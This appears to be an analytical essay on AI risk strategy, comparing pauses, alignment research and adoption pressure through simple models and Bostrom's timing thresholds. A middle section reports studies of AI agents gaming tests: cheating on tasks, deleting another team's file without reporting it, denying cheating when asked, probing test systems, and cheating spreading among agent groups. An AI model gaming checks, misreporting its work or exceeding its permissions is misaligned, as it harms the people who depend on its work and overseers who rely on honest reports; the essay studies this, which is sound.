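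On that question, Irving is unsure rather than pessimistic. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that the leading companies have broadly similar plans, which are to train models to have a good character, have models help supervise one another, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects an abrupt change when models become better than their supervisors, and doubts that good behaviour will carry over automatically.

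Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily produced horribly racist poems. The team could change the training and try again, but Irving, like Yudkowsky, worries that there might be no second try with a superintelligence. One old model doesn't show that newer ones will fail the same way, and Irving accepts that good behaviour may carry over better in newer models, but he thinks people rely too much on it carrying over.

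Irving's history with Dario Amodei supports his claim that such disagreements last. By his account, they sketched opposite views on a blackboard at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to remain good as it grew, and Irving expected this to fail somewhere above human level. Seven years of much better models have not settled the disagreement, but they could not have been a decisive test because neither view predicted a failure below human level.

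One way to find out whether an estimate comes from ignorance is to ask what could move it, and how far. Imagine two people who both put the risk at 50 percent. The first thinks the outcome depends on chance events that nobody can foresee. The second thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10 percent, because good behaviour carries over, or 90 percent, because it does not. A finding four times as likely if the risk is 90 percent as if it is 10 percent would raise the second person's estimate to 74 percent and leave the first person's unchanged. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic for a similar purpose. The graph shows beliefs about how hard alignment is as curves on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. A wide curve expresses ignorance, while a narrow one expresses a definite view.

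Someone who does not know the source can still compare responses. If the four cases in the four-case model are given equal weight, the five-year halt lowers the expected risk by about 16 points, raising adoption to 60 percent lowers it by 10, and doubling research productivity lowers it by 8. Those figures depend on the model's invented inputs, but the method works with other inputs.

A pause would reduce Irving's kind of ignorance only if researchers can learn something about superintelligence without building it. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the problems of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. A proof that some approach fails would also be useful, because companies could then abandon it. If the experiments turn out to be poor guides to superintelligence, a pause would only postpone the risk. Irving would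 still favour slowing down, partly because he thinks society could spend years learning to use existing models better.

### Observations that could separate the sources

Researchers can also look for evidence in how known problems develop. For any kind of bad behaviour, they could record when someone discovers it, when the first developer nearly eliminates it, and when the others do the same. If the first remedy usually arrives after the next generation of models, research is too slow for the time available. If a remedy arrives quickly but other developers take years to use it, adoption is the greater problem. Remedies that work on one generation and fail on each stronger one would suggest that current methods have a limit.

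Reward hacking, or getting a high score through a loophole, is a good candidate for such a record. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests that measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. The table combines results from the tracker and the article.

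| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

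Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

Uneven effort is a natural explanation for the differences in cheating rates. Two companies have brought cheating on these tasks below 5 percent, so a frontier model does not have to cheat in half its runs. If other companies could use the same methods at a reasonable cost, their high cheating rates would be due to not adopting them. Rates also vary widely within Google, and Anthropic's fell by ten points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a company's general attitude to safety cannot fully explain the differences.

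Capability could explain some of the rest. A better model may be able to finish a task honestly where a weaker one takes a shortcut. It may also recognise a test more easily, or cheat in ways that testers miss. Rogero (2026), writing for MIRI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If so, the lowest scores may understate how much the best models cheat. Gray Swan's ranking alone cannot separate effort from capability, because the developers with the most advanced models may also work hardest on this problem. A fairer comparison would use models of similar general ability, or copies of one model trained in different ways.

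An experiment in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to this. It gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated 33 percent of the time without a rule against cheating, and 8.5 percent of the time with a strict list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure. Capability cannot explain the drop, since the models were the same, so much of the cheating could be prevented with little effort. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four models an instruction made cheating more common. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computer systems, which suggests that the instructions blocked particular methods more than they changed what the models were trying to do.

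Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A low cheating score for an agent working alone may also not predict how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent did. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

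This matters because companies now run agents in large groups. Faisal reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. If 1,200 agents each cheated independently at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent, about ten would cheat. But in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

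The spread in Gray Swan's results therefore supports uneven effort as an explanation for how often current models cheat on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Paul Christiano accepts that much of this kind of cheating is fixable. He told Patel that closing loopholes and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, though he is less confident that current methods could control superintelligence. Yudkowsky could accept a cheating rate of zero without changing his mind, because he expects the fatal problems to appear only in much stronger systems. A high rate that no developer could lower would have strongly supported the pessimists, so the low rates should count a little against them.

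Later results from the same tests would be more informative. If the weaker models from xAI and Google still cheat in half their runs a year from now, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's stay below 5 percent, slow adoption will look like a larger part of the problem. If every developer reaches a low rate and the next generation of models then starts cheating in groups or hiding its cheating from auditors, that will strengthen the case that current methods are limited. To tell the difference, testers will have to keep some scenarios secret and add harder ones, since developers can otherwise train their models to pass the old tests without making them more honest.

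## Can a probability alone settle the choice?

Finding out why an estimate is high takes a lot of work, which would be unnecessary if the estimate alone were enough to choose a response. Some people think the exact figure hardly matters, while others would pay a great deal of money for a better one. Which view is right depends on the action being considered.

### The case for a rough estimate

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that once the chance of catastrophe is plausibly above 1 percent, a more precise estimate changes little. The writer put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any other cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, below 1 percent, so AI would be the top priority whether its risk was 2 percent or 90 percent. The writer also challenged readers to name a safety project they would fund at 90 to 99 percent but not at 1 to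 10 percent. A worldwide halt is an obvious answer, because it would cost far more than a research grant.

A commenter called Nathan compared humanity to someone in a car without brakes, heading down a steep road towards a cliff. Whether the driver has one minute or ten days matters a lot, because the time left determines what the driver can try. The exact chance of dying in the fall matters only if it persuades the driver to act. This argument is convincing as long as none of the driver's options has much of a downside. If swerving might hit pedestrians, the driver would want to know how dangerous the fall was.

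People made a similar argument about government action when discussing Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, which countries would enforce militarily if necessary. One participant found it very weird that anyone's view of such a policy might depend on whether the risk this century was 10 percent or 90 percent. A disagreement about causes seemed more natural to them. For example, someone might find 10 percent scarily high and think a sane world would respond to large training runs far more aggressively than to new nuclear programmes, but still oppose government involvement because real governments would probably make things worse.

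Another participant put the risk this century above 10 percent but opposed bombing chips in other countries. They accepted that an overwhelmingly important goal can justify drastic action, but did not think the bombing would do much for safety. They also put the risk from any single system trained in the next five years below 1 percent, so the period the estimate covered mattered too.

### Where the level of risk changes the answer

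The commenter who would have preferred credible estimates to billions of dollars said that such estimates determine budgets as well as whether an action does good or harm. To see how they affect budgets, suppose a programme removes a tenth of whatever AI risk there is. It lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 1 percent, and by 9 points if the risk is 90 percent. If the same money could instead eliminate a 0.5 percent risk from pandemics, the AI programme would be better only if the AI risk was above 5 percent.

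A 1 percent risk is therefore not enough by itself to put AI first, even if every other risk is smaller. But someone who is sure the risk is above 5 percent doesn't need to know whether it is 50 or 80 to make this choice. Dagon, another commenter, thought that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably didn't matter, but that people didn't yet agree on the order of magnitude. The writer accepted this as a better way to put the original claim.

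The level of risk matters more when an action does harm of its own. A treaty enforced by threats might start a war, for example. Let P be the AI risk at the start, f the fraction of it that an action removes, and h the harm the action does, measured as the added probability of an equally bad outcome. Ignoring the small overlap between the two dangers, the action is worthwhile when

f × P > h, or P > h / f.

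This gives a threshold for P, but the threshold depends on the source of the estimate. Suppose that enforcing a five-year halt adds a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. If alignment is solvable and developers will use the solution, the halt removes a fraction 1 − e^(−5λ) of the risk, whatever the initial risk. At the research productivity of the little-time case, that fraction is 67 percent, so the halt is worthwhile if the risk is above about 7 percent. At the productivity of the slow-research case, the fraction is less than 11 percent, and the threshold rises to 47 percent. If no solution exists, or developers would ignore it, a temporary halt removes none of the risk and is not justified at any value of P.

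Two people who both put the risk at 30 percent should therefore disagree about this halt if one thinks alignment research is fast and the other thinks it is slow. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent should also disagree if both think the research is slow. So the participant who found that disagreement weird was right only about actions that do little harm or remove most of the risk.

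The writer of the post had replied that any risk above 1 percent seems enough to show whether an intervention is good or bad. At a risk of exactly 1 percent, the same halt would be worthwhile only if its harm was below 0.67 percentage points with fast research, or about 0.1 points with slow research. A well-run voluntary pause might meet that standard, but a halt enforced by air strikes almost certainly would not. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that a nuclear war over AI could also do harm by discrediting alignment for a long time and making countries less able to cooperate.

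### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since people now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

Bostrom gets his 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He gets the 1,400 years after a successful launch from the annual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, about 0.07 percent, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. With these figures, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

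Bostrom has cautioned that this shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a risk of up to 97 percent is acceptable. Those assumptions leave out, among other things, how the benefits and deaths are distributed. He was answering a critic who had asked readers to imagine a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and would give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in the original gamble, but most people would find the certain deaths horrifying. The critic thought the gamble was even worse, because in the imagined launch the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants.

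Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the two have the same consequences. He may be right, but then the decision needs moral premises that life expectancy doesn't provide.

How people value their own future matters too. If they discount later years at a rate ρ, the threshold becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ / q₁) × (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ),

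where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Without discounting, this is the general formula in Bostrom's paper. The table applies it to several assumptions.

| Life after a successful launch | Threshold, all years counted equally | Threshold, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no better than now | 97% | 44% |
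| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years, no better than now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |

A person who puts the risk at 50 percent could find it well below or well above the highest acceptable level, depending on the assumptions they chose. Bostrom notes that people with different life expectancies should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With 3 percent discounting and a potential gain of 1,400 years of life that are good but no better than now, someone with ten years left on average should accept a risk of up to 76 percent, while someone with sixty years left should accept up to 34 percent.

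The threshold changes again for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival. If they think humanity has a 60 percent chance of lasting without superintelligence, and that the future would be equally good either way, they should prefer launching now to never launching only if the risk is below 40 percent. Many would have a lower threshold because they are more optimistic about a future without superintelligence.

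### Launching now, later or never

The calculation also allows only two choices, launching now or never launching. If the risk is below the threshold, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting may be better than both.

In the four-case model, the risk starts at 80 percent both when time is short and when research is slow, which is below Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent. Launching at that risk gives people an average of 280 more years, against 40 if nobody ever launches. When time is short, a five-year halt raises the average to about 920 years, even after allowing for people who die during the halt, while doubling research productivity raises it to about 500. When research is slow, doubling productivity still gives about 500 years, but the halt gives only about 360. The starting risk and the threshold are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether a halt or more research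 would help people more.

Some people defend the two-way choice by arguing that a pause would become permanent. wolajacy (2026) says in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. In this account, AI progress looks exponential because of rapid investment, and investors are easily frightened. If a pause broke the momentum, restarting would be difficult, and progress would depend on the slower improvement of computer chips.

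Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares worrying that it will to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will probably not forget about it.

The acceptable risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on what the pause achieves. On the life-expectancy figures above, a five-year halt in the little-time case is better than launching on schedule unless the halt has more than a 73 percent chance of becoming permanent. In the slow-research case, a 24 percent chance is enough to make the halt worse than launching on schedule. Someone who fears an AI winter could therefore reasonably support a pause if they thought researchers were close to a solution.

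Grace's argument is stronger. Investors largely abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times. Even if wolajacy is right about investment, better chips would keep making AI cheaper to develop, so a collapse would more likely cause a long delay than a permanent stop. That delay could still be a serious loss for people who are old or ill.

### Choosing without knowing the source

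When the four cases were equally likely, a five-year halt lowered the expected risk more than doubled research or wider adoption did. Other credences can change that order. Suppose someone gives the little-time case a 10 percent chance and each of the other three cases 30 percent. After a five-year halt, their expected risk is

0.1 × 26 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 80,

or about 72 percent. The table repeats this calculation for each action and for two other sets of credences.

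| Little time | Slow research | Probably unsolvable | Not adopted | Risk after doubled research | Risk after five-year halt | Risk after adoption rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 72% | 64% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 67% | 69% | 76% |

Every row of the table starts with a risk of 80 percent, yet a halt is best in the top row, coordination to raise adoption in the middle row, and research in the bottom row. These figures assume, as the original model does, that each action succeeds and costs the same, so a low chance of achieving a halt would make it less attractive in every row.

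Because the halt works so well when time is short, even a modest chance of having little time strongly affects the choice. Doubling research beats the halt only if slow research is at least five times as likely as little time. Addressing the most likely source of risk can also be the wrong choice. Someone might assign 35 percent to non-adoption, 30 percent to little time, 20 percent to slow research and 15 percent to unsolvable alignment. The halt would then lower the expected risk by about 18 points, while coordination, which addresses non-adoption, would lower it by only 14.

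The chance that alignment is unsolvable does not affect the ranking, because none of the three actions helps in that case. A person who is 90 percent sure that nobody can solve alignment, and thinks a permanent ban is impossible, should choose among these actions by considering only the 10 percent chance that alignment can be solved. If a permanent ban is possible, their pessimism matters a great deal, because the ban would remove the whole risk.

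### Learning the source first

If someone considers the three cases equally likely, choosing the halt lowers the expected risk to 64 percent. If they could find out which case was true before choosing, they would pick the halt when time was short, research when research was slow, and coordination when developers would ignore a solution. That information would lower the expected risk by about 12 more percentage points, to about 53 percent.

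Most of that value comes from learning whether developers would adopt a solution. Someone who learned only this would choose coordination if developers would not adopt one and the halt if they would, for an expected risk of about 54 percent. A more accurate estimate of the starting risk would add no value here, because that risk is 80 percent in every case. This is a good reason to spend more on studies of how developers respond to new safety methods and less on another survey of p(doom).

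But if the investigation takes a year, its answer comes too late for a halt in the little-time case, where the risk stays at 80 percent. The expected risk is then about 66 percent, slightly higher than if the person had chosen the halt immediately without investigating. Investigating during a halt avoids this problem.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a developer that learns about risk by testing its AI. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages to 50. Each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at the time, so one test at the start would move the developer's estimate to about 20 percent if the system passed, or about 80 percent if it failed. Researchers repeat the tests as they make the system safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of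 setting a launch date in advance.

Such tests could be very useful for deciding whether to launch, but only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, as Bostrom stresses. They would not show why a system was dangerous. After a failed test, the developer would know that the risk was around 80 percent but not whether to use the delay to continue the same research, try a new approach, or get rivals to wait too.

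Governments may also need people who can interpret this kind of evidence. In a draft comment on American AI policy, Herd wrote that he did not know what the government should do, and mainly recommended forming groups competent to think the problem through. On a one-year timeline, that would be too slow to be the only response, but such groups would still be useful if a halt allowed more time.

### Doing several things at once

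Uncertainty about the source does not by itself justify splitting money evenly between responses. With equal credences and equal costs, an even split between research and adoption lowers the expected risk by a little over 9 points, while spending everything on adoption lowers it by 10. Splitting is better if the first money spent on each response achieves more than later money, or if the two efforts strengthen each other.

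A halt and research strengthen each other slightly. Together they lower the expected risk to about 54 percent, two percentage points lower than if their separate effects were simply added, because the more productive researchers also get extra years. Carlsmith describes a broader connection between safety progress (the ability to make new AI safe), risk evaluation (the ability to track how dangerous it is) and capability restraint (the ability to slow or steer development when necessary). Finding a danger achieves little if nobody can stop development, and a government that can stop it may do so at the wrong time if its evaluations are poor.

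Dividing the work also makes sense because people have different skills. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are not pursuing plans likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that they lobby AI companies or California's government for a pause or aggressive pacing in that time, and turn to the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs. He recommends that technical people help measure AI progress and investigate signs of danger, but wants some of them to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

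This division is reasonable for short timelines, since few lobbyists could become useful alignment researchers within a year. It also leaves some protection if the lobbying fails. Alexander's combination of campaigning for Plan A and preparing for Plan C has the same advantage. He says the wider field, like MIRI, was right to put more effort into a pause once ChatGPT made one look more likely.

### Herd and cousin_it

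In late November 2026, Herd and cousin_it published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, an exchange on this choice. They wrote statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop. Their positions had not converged in an earlier debate, but this time they converged a lot, and each persuaded the other on many points.

Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical digest written by an AI, reports that cousin_it thinks activism for a slowdown is undervalued and wants to move some money towards it, because AI companies act faster than society does. One argument for activism is that Ralph Nader made cars safer without working on car technology. The comparison fits best if developers are ignoring safety methods that already exist. Seat belts were available when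 Nader began campaigning in the 1960s, so carmakers mostly needed pressure to use them. No equivalent exists yet for superintelligence, though a slowdown could give researchers time to develop one.

Herd says the choice depends on the project, and that broad arguments cannot settle it. This differs markedly from his 2024 rule, which made the choice depend on how hard alignment is. The new exchange includes simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. Two people can use the spreadsheet to find which of their assumptions leads them to different actions, though it cannot make their estimates accurate.

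The exchange also considers whether alignment work can do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers remove the visible signs, frightening incidents may become rarer and people may become less cautious. Suppose in the little-time case a serious incident has a 60 percent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a five-year halt from 10 to 40 percent. The expected risk is then about 65 percent. A method that halves the chance of an incident but leaves the underlying danger unchanged raises the expected risk to 70 percent. If the method also doubles research productivity, the expected risk falls to 53 percent, even though a halt becomes less likely.

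Researchers therefore have good reason to avoid work that only makes models look safer, but little reason to abandon work that also removes the cause. According to Barlark, the exchange considers withholding alignment work until the last minute so that warning incidents can happen, and compares this to playing chicken with the headlights out. It also suggests that ideally fewer than 5 percent of alignment staff at AI companies should resign in public protest, while more capabilities staff should. If too many alignment staff resigned, only optimists might remain to judge whether the next model was safe.

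The exchange ends with a recommendation to work on both alignment and slowing down, and on better models for choosing between them. Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, a question he thinks people now judge largely by intuition. If they do, researchers could use current progress to estimate how much a year of delay or a larger research budget would lower the risk. Otherwise, even a carefully built model will rely on guesses for those numbers.
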